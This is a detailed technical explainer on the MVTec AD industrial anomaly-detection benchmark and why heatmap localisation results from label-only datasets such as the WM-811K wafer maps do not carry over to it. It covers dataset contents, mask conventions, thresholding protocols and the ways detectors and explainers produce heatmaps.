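# The MVTec AD benchmark and why defect localisation results from classification datasets do not carry over to it

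## What MVTec AD contains and how it differs from a labelled classification dataset

MVTec AD is a public collection of 5,354 photographs of industrial products and materials, some flawless and some defective, with a pixel-accurate outline around every defect. "AD" stands for anomaly detection, which means deciding whether an item departs from what is normal. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), all at the Munich machine-vision company MVTec Software, introduced the collection in *MVTec AD* because they knew of no other public set that covered many kinds of product and showed exactly where each flaw lay. MVTec offers the images for non-commercial use, along with scripts for scoring results on them.

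Researchers also use the outlines to check heatmaps, which give every pixel of an image a score. Many heatmaps come from an explainer, a method that scores how much each pixel mattered to a trained model's output. Papers on factory inspection often show such heatmaps for datasets that have only class labels, where an expert has sorted each image into a class such as "scratch" but has not marked the defect. An explainer that beats another on such a dataset may not do so on MVTec AD. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (May 2026) compared four pairs of classifier and explainer on semiconductor wafer maps and then on MVTec AD. The pair that ranked first on the wafer maps ranked last on MVTec AD, though the full ranking did not reverse exactly.

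The two datasets have little in common beyond the fact that both concern manufacturing defects.

### The photographs

MVTec AD has 15 categories, five of textures and ten of objects. The textures are carpet and grid, which have regular patterns, and leather, tile and wood, which are irregular. The objects are bottle, cable, capsule, hazelnut, metal nut, pill, screw, toothbrush, transistor and zipper. Bottles and metal nuts are rigid, cables bend, and hazelnuts vary naturally. Toothbrushes, capsules and pills lie in roughly the same pose in every picture, while metal nuts, screws and hazelnuts lie at random angles.

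Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021) describe the set most fully in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*. They photographed everything with an industrial colour camera under tightly controlled lighting, which they deliberately altered for some objects to add variety. They then cropped the images to squares between 700 and 1,024 pixels a side. Grid, screw and zipper images come only in greyscale, since greyscale cameras are also common in factories. Each image shows a different physical item, rather than the same item in several poses, so a program cannot do well on a test image merely because the same item appeared in training.

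The training set has 3,629 images, all free of defects. The test set has 1,725, of which 467 are good and 1,258 defective. Training only on good images reflects factory conditions, where good parts are plentiful, defective ones are rare, and nobody knows beforehand which defects will occur. Defects are far more common in the test set than on a production line, appearing in nearly three quarters of the images. The number of training images also varies by category, with 391 for hazelnut and only 60 for toothbrush.

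Carpet, a typical texture, has 280 training images, 28 good test images and 89 defective test images. The defective images cover five types: 19 show a colour defect, 17 a cut, 17 a hole, 17 metal contamination and 19 a thread. They contain 97 defective regions in total, so most show a single flaw. Because patches of good carpet look much alike, a defect tends to stand out from its immediate surroundings.

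The transistor category is harder in one respect. It has 213 training images, 60 good test images and 40 defective ones, ten each with a bent lead, a cut lead, a damaged case and a misplaced component. A missing lead leaves only background, which is normal elsewhere in the picture, so recognising the defect requires knowing what a whole transistor looks like. The best method overall in the 2021 comparison by Bergmann and colleagues scored small patches one at a time, and it failed to detect a transistor's missing lead. The runner-up, which also worked patch by patch, missed a cable in which one inner wire had brown insulation instead of blue.

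The dataset has 73 defect types, about five per category, ranging from one for toothbrush to eight for cable. The 57 defective grid images contain 170 defect regions, three per image on average, while the 40 defective transistor images contain 44.

Bergmann and colleagues made all of these defects by hand, carefully imitating flaws that might occur in a real factory. They kept each flaw to a small area so that they could outline it precisely. As a result, MVTec AD contains few faults that spread thinly over a whole item with no clear edge, and a method that handles its scratches and holes well does not necessarily handle diffuse faults.

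### The outlines

MVTec AD includes a defect mask for every defective image. The mask is the same size as the image and assigns each pixel *p* a value *G*(*p*), which is 1 if the annotators judged the pixel defective and 0 if not. The team that made the dataset drew and reviewed all 1,888 connected defective regions.

A mask contains more information than a good-or-defective label. The mask determines the label, since an image is defective exactly when *G*(*p*) = 1 for at least one pixel. But the label "defective" on an image of a carpet with a hole doesn't give the hole's location or size.

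Some earlier inspection datasets marked defects more precisely than an image label does, but less precisely than a pixel mask. Bergmann and colleagues list a 2007 set of computer-generated textures with ellipses around the defects, and a set of 1,800 steel-surface images with rectangles around the defects. Pixel-accurate masks existed before MVTec AD, for instance in a set of 1,344 images of magnetic tiles, but that set covers a single texture.

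Drawing a mask requires decisions, and three of the annotators' rules affect any later comparison with a heatmap:

- Where a pixel lay on the border of a defect or in an ambiguous area, the annotators preferred to mark it as defective. The masks are therefore a bit generous at the edges.
- Where a part was missing, they marked the place where it should have been. A mask can thus cover pixels that look entirely ordinary.
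- Where a part was bent or otherwise deformed, they marked both the deformed part and the place it should have occupied.

The mask for a transistor with a bent lead covers both the crooked metal and the strip of background where a straight lead would run. A heatmap that highlights only the crooked metal would satisfy most engineers, but it loses points for missing the rest of the mask. If the lead is gone altogether, a heatmap that highlights the remaining stub may miss the mask almost completely. These cases don't make the masking rules wrong, because a system that compares an item with a mental or stored template should notice the empty place as well. But the score measures agreement with these particular conventions, which puts an explainer that tends to highlight visible material at a disadvantage in categories with missing or displaced parts.

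Defective pixels make up only 2.7% of all pixels in the test images. Good test images have none, so the share within the defective images is higher, at a little under 4%. A heatmap that marked nothing would still be correct for more than 97% of the pixels, so plain pixel accuracy is close to useless here.

The defect regions also vary so much in size that Bergmann and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale. They warn that any per-pixel score favours large defects, because finding one large region can make up for missing many small ones. This bias is often a problem in factories, where a small crack may matter as much as a large stain.

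### WM-811K, a dataset with labels only

Jia and colleagues started from WM-811K, a set of wafer maps. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips, called dies. The factory tests the dies and records the results in a wafer map, which is a small grid. A cell holds 0 where there is no die, 1 for a die that works and 2 for a die that failed. The wafer is round and the grid is rectangular, so the corners are always 0.

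Wu, Jang and Chen (2015), in *Wafer map failure pattern recognition and similarity ranking for large-scale data sets*, assembled 811,457 such maps from real production. They wanted to recognise failure patterns and rank wafers by similarity, because a pattern can help engineers find the cause. For example, a ring of dead dies along the edge suggests a different fault from a line across the middle. The dataset has no outlines, since neither task needs them.

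Experts labelled 172,950 of the maps. They did not review the other 638,507, so nothing can be inferred about a wafer from a missing label. The labels fall into nine classes, eight of which name a pattern. *MM-WAE*, a 2026 study of wafer-map recognition with few labels, lists 9,680 maps in Edge-Ring, 5,189 in Edge-Loc (a patch on the edge), 4,294 in Center, 3,593 in Loc (a patch elsewhere), 1,193 in Scratch, 866 in Random, 555 in Donut and 149 in Near-full, where almost every die has failed. The ninth class, None, has 147,431 maps, so a program that always answered "None" would be right on more than 85% of the labelled maps, as *Noise-Robust Wafer Map Defect Classification via CNN-ESN Hybrid Architecture* (2026) notes.

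"None" means no systematic pattern. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, points out that a map labelled "none" may still contain failed dies that do not form a shape the experts recognised. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wafer Map Defect Classification Using Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation and Convolutional Neural Network*, therefore go too far in describing the 147,431 wafers in this class as intact.

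A WM-811K wafer map marks every failed die with the value 2, but this makes it a defect mask only in a weak sense. The 2s do not distinguish failures that belong to the labelled pattern from the scattered failures that a wafer without any pattern can also have. For a Scratch wafer, someone would have to decide which failed dies lie on the scratch, and WM-811K contains no record of such decisions. *Deep learning driven silicon wafer defect segmentation and classification* (2025) describes the dataset as lacking any pixel-level defect annotation, and its research team had to generate their own masks. Jia and colleagues measured how well their heatmaps correlated with the positions of failed dies, but they also state that the dataset has no pixel-level ground truth. For some classes, such as Random, it is hard to see what an outline would enclose because the failures are spread all over the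 wafer.

The labels can be debatable. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) shows examples in which the visible pattern fits the label only weakly, and attributes part of the difficulty of WM-811K to fragmented patterns and to classes that have no clear boundary between them, such as Donut and Center. Tolani also found 92 identical maps in both the training and test sets supplied with the data, and three pairs of identical maps in which the two copies had different labels.

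Tolani also ran an experiment that shows how little a class label may have to do with a particular place in the image. Tolani made four versions of each of 25,513 maps from the eight pattern classes. The first kept only the grid of dies, with every failure erased. The second had the right number of failed dies, scattered at random over the wafer. The third divided the wafer into eight concentric bands and placed the right number of failures at random within each band. The fourth was the original map. Tolani then trained the same small neural network on each version, keeping wafers from the same production lot, and identical maps, together on one side of the split.

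The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The network scored 0.38 from the layout alone, 0.58 with the number of failures, 0.74 with their rough distance from the centre and 0.86 with the full map. Tolani estimates that random guessing would score about 0.125. For the Edge-Ring class, the network's F1 was 0.90 on maps that showed no failures, compared with 0.97 on the originals. For Near-full, adding the number of failures raised the score from 0.05 to 0.95. The score for Scratch doubled from 0.35 to 0.70 only when the exact positions were restored.

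So a network can often get a wafer's class right without knowing where any die failed. Tolani suggests this may be because factories make certain layouts by processes prone to certain faults. A classifier that learned this association would rely partly on the shape of the grid, and a heatmap that correctly showed its evidence would highlight cells that no engineer would call defective. The experiment does not prove that networks trained on full maps behave this way, since they might ignore the layout once the failures are visible, and Tolani tried only one network design. But it does mean we cannot assume that a good heatmap should highlight the failed dies.

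### The two datasets side by side

| | MVTec AD | WM-811K |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Photographs of 15 kinds of product and material | Grids of test results from silicon wafers |
| Number of images | 5,354 | 811,457, of which 172,950 have a label |
| Images without a defect or pattern | 4,096 (77%) | 147,431 (85% of the labelled maps) |
| Image size | 700 to 1,024 pixels a side | 99.9% of the maps with a pattern fit into 160 by 160 |
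| Pixel values | Full colour, or greyscale in three categories | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Annotation of a defective item | Defect type and a mask of the defective pixels | One class label |
| Kinds of defect | 73, counted category by category | Eight patterns |
| Origin of the defects | Made by hand and kept to small areas | Real production, sometimes across the whole wafer |
| Repeated items | None: one physical item per image | 92 identical maps on both sides of the supplied split |
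| Ways to check a heatmap | Against the model and against the mask | Against the model only |

The difference in scale is larger than it appears in the table. Jia and colleagues resized every wafer map to 64 by 64 cells, so each map has 4,096 cells that still take one of three values. A 1,024 by 1,024 photograph from MVTec AD has more than a million pixels, 256 times as many, and most of the photographs have three colour channels. Blanking out a cell on a wafer map turns a die into background, which is a value the map already uses, but a photograph of leather has no natural value for a blank pixel.

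### Terms for comparing heatmaps

Anomaly detection usually means learning from normal examples alone and then judging new ones. A program might study photographs of 391 good hazelnuts and then have to decide whether a new hazelnut with a thin crack is normal. Bergmann and colleagues reserve the term for cases like this one, where the odd item is nearly identical to the normal ones and differs in a small area. They use "novelty detection" for the easier case in which the odd items are of a different kind. Researchers had often tested detectors on the easier case by taking a classification dataset, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, and treating some classes as outliers. Bergmann and colleagues argue that success on such tests leaves it unclear how a method would handle subtle flaws. This concern about carrying results from classification data over to inspection predates the comparison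 of explainers.

A heatmap, however it is produced, gives each pixel *p* a score *A*(*p*). For a carpet photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that is 1,048,576 scores. Turning them into a region requires choosing a threshold *t* and keeping the pixels with *A*(*p*) > *t*. The same heatmap may give a region that covers half the carpet at a low threshold and only a few specks inside the hole at a high one.

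One way to get a heatmap is to apply an explainer to a trained model. RISE, for example, covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the model's confidence each time. It gives high scores to pixels that were visible when confidence was high. If a network classifies a wafer as Center, RISE would give the middle of the map high scores, provided the network's confidence depends on the middle.

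Faithfulness is how well a heatmap ranks the pixels that the model relies on, under a stated test. For example, if a network classifies a wafer as Donut with 90% confidence, one can blank out the cells that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and track the confidence. If the confidence drops sharply at once, the highest-ranked cells are ones the network was using, whereas little change means the heatmap missed them. The test needs no annotator, so Jia and colleagues could run it on WM-811K.

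Localisation is how well a heatmap matches the defect mask. A heatmap that covers the hole in a carpet and little else has good localisation, regardless of which model produced it or how that model reached its answer. Localisation can be measured on MVTec AD but not on WM-811K, which has no defect masks.

A heatmap can locate a defect well without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose the defective transistors in a training set all happened to lie on a slightly darker background, and a classifier learned to rely on the background. A heatmap that highlighted the bent lead would match the mask but misrepresent the classifier. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and score badly against the mask.

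## Setting the task: learning from good parts only, or classifying good against defective

Bergmann and colleagues built MVTec AD for detectors that learn from good parts only and flag whatever departs from them. Explainers are usually applied to classifiers, which learn from examples of each class to tell the classes apart. Researchers therefore have to rearrange the images before they can compare explainers on MVTec AD, and this changes both what the model learns and what its heatmaps can show.

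### The official protocol

Each of the 15 categories serves as a separate dataset. A researcher trains a detector on the 280 photographs of good carpet, tests it on the 117 carpet test images, and then trains a new detector for grid. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which proposes one such detector, follows this convention and averages the 15 results with equal weight, so the 42 toothbrush test images count as much as the 167 pill test images.

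Papers often call this unsupervised learning. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, prefer the term "one-class", because the detector trains only on good images and somebody has to have checked that they are good. The check matters. When they swapped 16% of the good training images in three other inspection datasets for defective ones, the image AUROC of a detector called SimpleNet fell from 80.4% to 68.8%. (Image AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random defective image a higher score than a random good one.)

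For each test image, the detector computes an anomaly map, which scores how abnormal each pixel looks. The simplest detector that Bergmann and colleagues tried, the Variation Model, aligns the training photographs of an object, such as a bottle, and records the mean and standard deviation of the grey value at each position. If a spot on the rim has a mean grey value of 120 with a standard deviation of 5, and a new bottle has a grey value of 150 there, the spot is six standard deviations from the mean and gets a high score.

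A factory also needs one number for the whole part. Coscia, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *OneN*, take the highest value anywhere in the map:

s = max *A*(*p*) over all pixels *p*

Using the highest pixel score as the image score catches tiny defects, but a single noisy pixel can get a good part flagged as defective. *DeSTSeg* (2022), another detector paper, instead averages the *T* highest pixel scores, where the researcher tunes *T*. Suppose *T* is 100 and normal pixels score 1. One noisy pixel with a score of 9 gives the image a score of 9 under the maximum but only 1.08 under the average. Averaging also makes small defects harder to detect, since the image score for a defect covering 20 pixels that each score 6 drops from 6 to 2.

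### Setting the threshold from good parts

The detector still needs a threshold *t* above which a pixel or an image counts as defective. Bergmann and colleagues wanted to set it without any defective images, even if a few were at hand, because those few might not resemble the defects that turn up later. They put aside a random 10% of the good training images in each category as a validation set, which comes to 28 carpets but only six toothbrushes, and tried four rules on the anomaly maps of these images:

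- The maximum rule sets *t* to the highest score of any validation pixel, so the detector flags nothing on the validation images.
- The *p*-quantile rule sets *t* so that a share *p* of the validation pixels passes as normal. They used *p* = 0.99, which leaves one pixel in a hundred above the threshold.
- The *k*-sigma rule sets *t* = μ + *k*σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the validation scores. They chose *k* to let 99% of pixels pass if the scores followed a normal distribution, which makes *k* about 2.33.
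- The maximum-area rule tolerates flagged pixels on good images as long as they form no connected patch above a set size. They allowed 0.1% of the image, which in a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a patch of about 32 by 32.

Bergmann and colleagues tried the rules on bottle, pill and wood, using the three best detectors for each. The maximum rule gave the fewest false alarms, but in some cases a few outlying pixels in the validation set pushed the threshold so high that the detector found no defects. The maximum-area rule was often only slightly less strict. The quantile and *k*-sigma rules should both have flagged about 1% of normal pixels, but flagged considerably more on the test images. These two rules also often gave very different thresholds for the same detector, which means the scores did not follow a normal distribution. Bergmann and colleagues concluded that no rule was reliable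 across detectors and categories.

These rules set a threshold for pixels, which does not work for whole images. If 1% of the pixels on good parts exceed *t* and an image's score is its highest pixel score, almost any good part could fail. An image threshold has to be set from image scores, and the validation set has only one per image. With six toothbrush images, the 99th percentile is little more than the highest of six scores.

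Many researchers avoid the problem by tuning the threshold on labelled test images. For each category, *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) picks the threshold that maximises the sum of precision and recall. *SuperAD* (2025) does something similar on MVTec AD 2, the harder successor to MVTec AD, although the final scores come from separate images whose masks are not public. MVTec AD 2 also includes a folder of good validation images, which MVTec AD lacks.

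In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) measured how many missed defects tuning on test labels can hide. When they set the threshold using only 10% of the defective images, the detector missed 30 of 92 leather defects and 58 of 119 screw defects in the full test. When they left two related kinds of surface damage out of the tuning for tile, it missed 28 of 30 defects, all of which it had caught when the tuning included them.

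Cools and colleagues also set thresholds from normal images alone. Dinomaly, a leading recent detector, had an accuracy of 0.98 with a threshold tuned on the test labels and 0.79 with one set from normal images. With the second threshold it still flagged every defective part, so all its errors were false alarms. If the accuracy pools all 1,725 test images, Dinomaly rejected about 360 of the 467 good parts, and calling every part defective would have given an accuracy of 0.73. Cools and colleagues attribute the failure to the detector giving its own training images lower scores than good parts it has never seen. After they changed the detector to bring the two sets of scores closer together, its accuracy with a threshold from normal images was 0.95.

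Some of the apparent false alarms may be real defects. Cools and colleagues found visible defects in test images from the "good" folders, including a loose thread in a carpet, a crack in a hazelnut and misaligned teeth on a zipper.

High benchmark scores can hide these problems because AUROC needs no threshold. Baitieva and colleagues note that the best image AUROC on MVTec AD exceeds 99.9%. Such a detector ranks the images almost perfectly, but it may still be hard to choose the cut-off without seeing the defective ones. *RoBiS* (2025) shows a similar gap for pixels on MVTec AD 2. Its threshold-free localisation scores are nearly equal for rice (62.3%) and wall plugs (62.2%), but its F1 scores after thresholding are 63.9% and 14.4%. The threshold may not be the only reason, since F1 also falls quickly when defects are small.

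### Recasting the data for a classifier

A one-class detector has no output for "defective" that an explanation method could trace back to pixels. Jia and colleagues therefore pooled all 15 categories into one set with two labels, good and defective. The 4,096 good images are the whole official training set plus the good test images, and the 1,258 defective images come from the official test set. They split the pool at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same proportion of the two labels in each part.

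| | Official protocol | Pooled classification |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15, one per category | One for all categories |
| Training images | 3,629, all good | 3,748, about 880 of them defective |
| Test images | 1,725, of which 73% defective | 803, of which 23.5% defective |
| Defect types seen in training | None | Practically all 73 |
| Decision | Score above a threshold from good images | Class with the higher probability |
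| Best constant answer | "Defective", right for 72.9% | "Good", right for 76.5% |
| Source of the heatmap | The detector's anomaly map | An explainer applied to the classifier |

The 76.5% is the share of good images in the dataset, 4,096 of 5,354. Jia and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good images and the accuracy on defective ones, on which a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 50%. Their four classifiers had a raw accuracy of 92% to 97%, so they had learned much more than to label every image good.

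The classifier has almost certainly trained on every kind of defect in its test. A defect type has about 17 images on average, and the rarest, a colour defect on wood, has eight. The chance that a random split puts none of those eight into the training part is about 0.3⁸, or one in 15,000. A classifier tested on a scratched capsule has therefore almost certainly trained on other scratched capsules, made by the same team and photographed with the same camera. The pooled version tests whether a model can recognise familiar kinds of flaw, whereas the official protocol tests whether it can detect flaws without having trained on any examples of them.

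For WM-811K, Jia and colleagues kept all wafers from one manufacturing lot in the same part of the split, because wafers from one lot tend to share defect patterns and a random split would have inflated the results. They did not group the MVTec AD images this way. No physical item appears twice in MVTec AD, so the same hazelnut cannot be in both the training and test sets, but a batch of hazelnuts with the same kind of hand-made hole resembles a manufacturing lot whose wafers share a fault. The closest equivalent of the lot split would keep whole defect types out of training, for example by training on carpets with cuts, holes and colour defects and testing on carpets with threads and metal contamination. This wouldn't work for toothbrush, which has only one defect type.

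Baitieva and colleagues draw the same distinction for detectors that learn from defective images. The usual test selects training examples at random from all defect types, and a harder "open-set" test includes types the model has not seen. They skipped the open-set test because the detectors already did poorly on the usual one. With 50 defective training images, the better of their two supervised detectors had an image AUROC of 87.8% on a set of pharmaceutical products. PatchCore, which compares patches of a new image with stored patches of good ones, scored 93.2% without any defective training images. With 1,000 defective training images on another dataset, the better supervised detector led by one point. These detectors differ from Jia and colleagues' classifiers, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the pooled task is easier just because it includes examples of defects.

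Jia and colleagues report evaluating heatmaps on 200 defective test images, but a test part of 803 images with the same proportion of defects as the whole would contain about 189. Either the 200 is approximate or some of the images came from outside the test part, in which case the classifier could have trained on them.

### How the product gives away part of the answer

Pooling the categories creates a cue that has nothing to do with defects. The proportion of defective images varies from product to product:

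- Transistor has 213 + 60 = 273 good images and 40 defective ones, so 40 / 313 = 12.8% are defective.
- Pill has 267 + 26 = 293 good images and 141 defective ones, so 141 / 434 = 32.5% are defective.

The other 13 categories lie between these two, from hazelnut at 14.0% to capsule at 31.1%. A classifier that recognised the product but ignored the defect could therefore still predict the label better than chance. If it ranked images only by the proportion of defective images in their category, it would rank a random defective image above a random good one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

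The type of product is a weak cue. Good images are the majority in every category, so the product alone can never make "defective" the better guess, but it can decide doubtful cases. Suppose a photograph shows a faint mark that is three times as common on defective parts as on good ones. For a pill, the mark raises the odds of a defect from 141:293 to 423:293, a probability of 59%. For a transistor, it raises them from 40:273 to 120:273, or 31%. The best answer for the same mark is therefore "defective" on the pill and "good" on the transistor.

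A network that has learned this relies partly on the shape of the pill, so a faithful heatmap would show some of that shape, while the defect mask contains only the mark. Training one classifier per category, as Coscia and colleagues did, would remove the cue but leave few images to learn from. The toothbrush category, for example, has only 30 defective images in total.

### Why part of a defect can be enough

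Even without any such cue, a classifier and a localiser learn different things. The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy,

*L* = −log *q*

where *q* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The defect mask does not appear in this formula. Any feature that brings *q* close to 1 on the training images makes the loss small, whether it covers the defect, a corner of it or something beside it. The loss also pushes less and less as it succeeds. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class is *q* − 1, so at *q* = 0.98 the push is only a fiftieth of its greatest size. If the network can already recognise a defect from one part, it has little reason to learn to use the rest.

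Suppose a scratch on a piece of wood is 600 pixels long and 8 pixels wide, so its mask covers 4,800 pixels. The left end, which is 100 pixels long and covers 800 pixels, has a ragged edge that never occurs on good wood, and the network has learned to recognise that edge. The network classifies the image correctly and confidently, and a perfectly faithful heatmap highlights only those 800 pixels. Its intersection over union (IoU) with the mask, which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, is 800 / 4,800, or 0.17. The heatmap would therefore score poorly against the mask, even though both the classifier and the explainer worked correctly.

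A segmentation network trains on masks and is penalised for each pixel it gets wrong. If it marked only the left end of the scratch, it would be wrong on the other 4,000 pixels, and training would keep adjusting it to cover them.

A one-class detector never sees a mask in training either, but it compares each small patch of the wood with good wood. A patch from the middle of the scratch looks abnormal even when the left end is more obvious, so the anomaly map tends to cover the whole scratch. If the image score is the map's maximum, it depends on only one pixel, and one end of the scratch would still be enough for the detector to reject the part. But the detector has to score every patch before it can take that maximum.

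By this argument, a classifier may rely on only part of a defect, but it does not always have to. Training on images in which a random crop cuts off one end of the scratch would push the network to recognise the other end too. Jia and colleagues varied their training images with rotations, flips and noise, which mostly leave a scratch whole.

Coscia and colleagues provide some evidence that accurate classification and accurate localisation don't always go together. They trained classifiers on artificial defects from an image generator and tested them on the real defects of MVTec AD. Some networks learned from labels alone, while others were also given masks during training to steer their attention towards the defect. They scored the networks' heatmaps by pixel AUROC, the chance that a random defective pixel scores above a random normal one. In the smallest network, masks raised the pixel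 AUROC from 59% to 82%, while accuracy at distinguishing good parts and the various defect types fell from 34% to 30%. The middle-sized network followed the same pattern, but in the largest both figures rose.

Those accuracies are poor, since always giving the most common answer would have scored 31%. Heatmaps from such inaccurate classifiers are weak evidence of what a good classifier would highlight. Still, the smaller networks became much better at covering defects without becoming better at classifying them, as one would expect if predicting the label does not require using the whole defect.

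### Two labels or many

WM-811K has nine classes, while the pooled version of MVTec AD has two. *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection* (Elion, Tabti and Budynek) treats binary and multi-class classification as separate formulations of inspection. A binary classifier predicts whether a part has a defect, and a multi-class classifier predicts which kind. On steel-surface images, the paper's multi-class networks misclassified an inclusion (foreign material in the steel) as a scratch. A binary classifier could not make that error, because both belong to the class "defective".

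A network tends to need more evidence to predict finer labels. It may have to follow a mark for some distance to tell a scratched pill from a cracked one, but it needs only some sign of damage to label a pill defective. Pill, wood, cable and zipper also have a defect type called "combined", presumably for parts with more than one kind of flaw. A binary classifier needs evidence of only one flaw to label such a part defective, while a network that has to predict "combined" needs evidence of at least two. On wafer maps the class often depends on position, since a cluster of failed dies is labelled Center in one place and Edge-Loc in another. So the labels could explain part of the difference between heatmaps on the two datasets, even for the same network and explainer.

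A classifier trained on 70% of the defective images in MVTec AD would have about 12 for each of the 73 defect types. Coscia and colleagues instead trained their multi-class networks on published sets of artificial images, with roughly 500 per type, but accuracy on capsules, pills and screws often stayed below 30%.

The term "multi-class" has another meaning in recent work on detectors. *MambaADv2* (2026) compares detectors on six benchmarks "under the multi-class setting", in which one detector learns several products at once, still from normal images only.

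### Shrinking the photographs

Jia and colleagues reduced every MVTec AD image to 256 by 256 pixels. If a photograph was 1,024 pixels a side, each new pixel stands for 16 old ones, and a chip of 12 by 12 pixels shrinks from 144 pixels to nine. A hairline scratch also loses contrast. If it is two pixels wide and 60 grey levels darker than the wood, averaging over four-by-four blocks leaves a line one pixel wide that is at most 30 levels darker. The network may then have to rely on some larger sign of damage, if there is one.

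Detectors face the same loss, since the official protocol does not fix the input size. Bergmann and colleagues also ran several of their detectors at 256 pixels. Baitieva and colleagues tested the effect of input size on 12 categories from three other datasets, at 128, 256 and 512 pixels a side. PatchCore's best F1 score for marking defective pixels rose from 30% to 44% to 57%, and its image AUROC also improved at each step. For another detector, RD4AD, going from 256 to 512 pixels raised pixel F1 from 50% to 56% but cut image AUROC from 91% to 83%. An input size that helps a model outline a defect may therefore make it worse at deciding whether an image contains one.

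Small defects remain hard for current detectors. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) included extremely small defects among several new difficulties in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*. The detectors they tested averaged below 60% on a localisation score. On MVTec AD, the best methods differ by less than a point on the same score.

Jia and colleagues shrank wafer maps with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies some cells and drops the rest instead of averaging them. A 160 by 160 map shrunk to 64 by 64 keeps only 16% of its cells, so a scratch one die wide can come out with gaps.

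## Producing the heatmap: a detector's own map or an explainer applied to a classifier

A one-class detector produces an anomaly map as part of every decision. A classifier outputs only a probability for each class, so an engineer has to run an explainer on it to get a heatmap. Two explainers can give very different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### Anomaly maps from a reconstruction

Some detectors try to redraw a part as it would look without a defect. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. In their 2021 comparison, Bergmann and colleagues used a list of 128 numbers for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which in colour has 196,608 values. With so little room, the network can store only what varies from one good part to the next. Given a hazelnut with a crack, it should rebuild the hazelnut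 without the crack, and the anomaly map is the squared difference between the two images:

*A*(*p*) = (*x*(*p*) − *x̂*(*p*))²

Here *x*(*p*) is the value of pixel *p* in the photograph and *x̂*(*p*) is its value in the reconstruction. For example, a pixel on the undamaged part of the shell with a grey value of 120 that is reconstructed as 118 scores 4. A pixel in the crack with a grey value of 60 that is reconstructed as 115 scores 3,025.

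The method fails when the reconstruction is poor or when the defect hardly changes the pixel values. Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, and in the 2021 comparison the outline of a good hazelnut and the bristles of a toothbrush got high scores because the network couldn't redraw them sharply. A transparent stain on a tile got low scores because it barely changed the grey values. Bergmann and colleagues also tried comparing the structure of 11 by 11 pixel windows instead of single pixels. That version used greyscale images and missed a red stroke on leather.

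### Anomaly maps from a student and a teacher

Another approach compares networks instead of images. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) started with a "teacher" network that had learned to describe patches of everyday photographs from the large ImageNet collection. For each pixel *p*, the teacher outputs a list of numbers describing the square window around *p*. The researchers then trained several "student" networks of the same design to reproduce these numbers, using only defect-free images.

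On a good part of a carpet, the students match the teacher closely. At a hole, the teacher outputs numbers that the students have never practised, and they get them wrong. The regression error at pixel *p* is

*e*(*p*) = ‖*s*(*p*) − *t*(*p*)‖²

where *s*(*p*) is the average of the students' outputs and *t*(*p*) the teacher's output, rescaled by its mean and standard deviation on the training images. The students also start from different random weights, so they tend to agree on patches like those in training and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The anomaly map combines the error with this disagreement.

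This method came first in the 2021 comparison but did not detect the transistor's missing lead. Its windows were only 17, 33 or 65 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide. It also gave slightly raised scores to good transistor leads, because their strong reflections are hard to predict.

If a detector scores a part by the highest pixel in this kind of anomaly map, that pixel caused any rejection. But each pixel's score depends on the whole window around it, so undamaged carpet near a hole can also score high. The map does not show what was odd about the window, and a crack and an unusual reflection may both appear as bright spots.

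### FCDD, a detector whose output is the heatmap

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) presents Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a detector designed to be explainable. Earlier one-class networks mapped a whole image to one point, placing good images near a centre and others far from it, which gave a score but no location. FCDD keeps the spatial layout throughout. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 28 by 28 values, each of which depends only on a window of 62 by 62 pixels.

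If φ is one of the 784 output values, the heatmap entry at that position is

*a* = √(φ² + 1) − 1

which is zero when φ is zero and grows as φ moves away from zero in either direction. Let *m* be the mean of all the entries. The training loss is *m* for a good image and −log(1 − e^(−*m*)) for an anomalous one. At *m* = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 if the image is good and 2.35 if it is anomalous. At *m* = 3 it is 3 if the image is good and 0.05 if it is anomalous. Training therefore pushes the entries down on good images and up on anomalous ones, without any mask.

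Liznerski and colleagues made artificial anomalies for MVTec AD by scattering coloured blobs, which they call "confetti noise", over good images. Unrelated photographs work well as anomalies when the task is to tell cats from ships, but they are of little use for the subtle defects in MVTec AD.

The image score is the sum of the 784 entries, so each entry is exactly that position's contribution to the score. The full-size heatmap is less exact, because Liznerski and colleagues enlarge the grid by replacing each entry with a Gaussian blur centred on its window, and the width of the blur is a free choice. On MVTec AD, widening it from 4 to 14 pixels raised the pixel AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92 without changing the detector's decisions. In a separate test with six networks, increasing the window size from 53 to 243 pixels lowered the pixel AUROC from 0.88 to 0.75 and made the heatmaps more blob-like.

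In 2020, FCDD reached a pixel AUROC of 0.92 on MVTec AD, a record for detectors trained without real defects. The best earlier methods in the comparison had reached 0.89. Liznerski and colleagues then departed from the official protocol by adding one real defective image per defect type, about five per category, to the training data with its mask. Pixel AUROC rose to 0.96, with the largest gain on pills, from 0.81 to 0.97. Later detectors have passed both overall figures.

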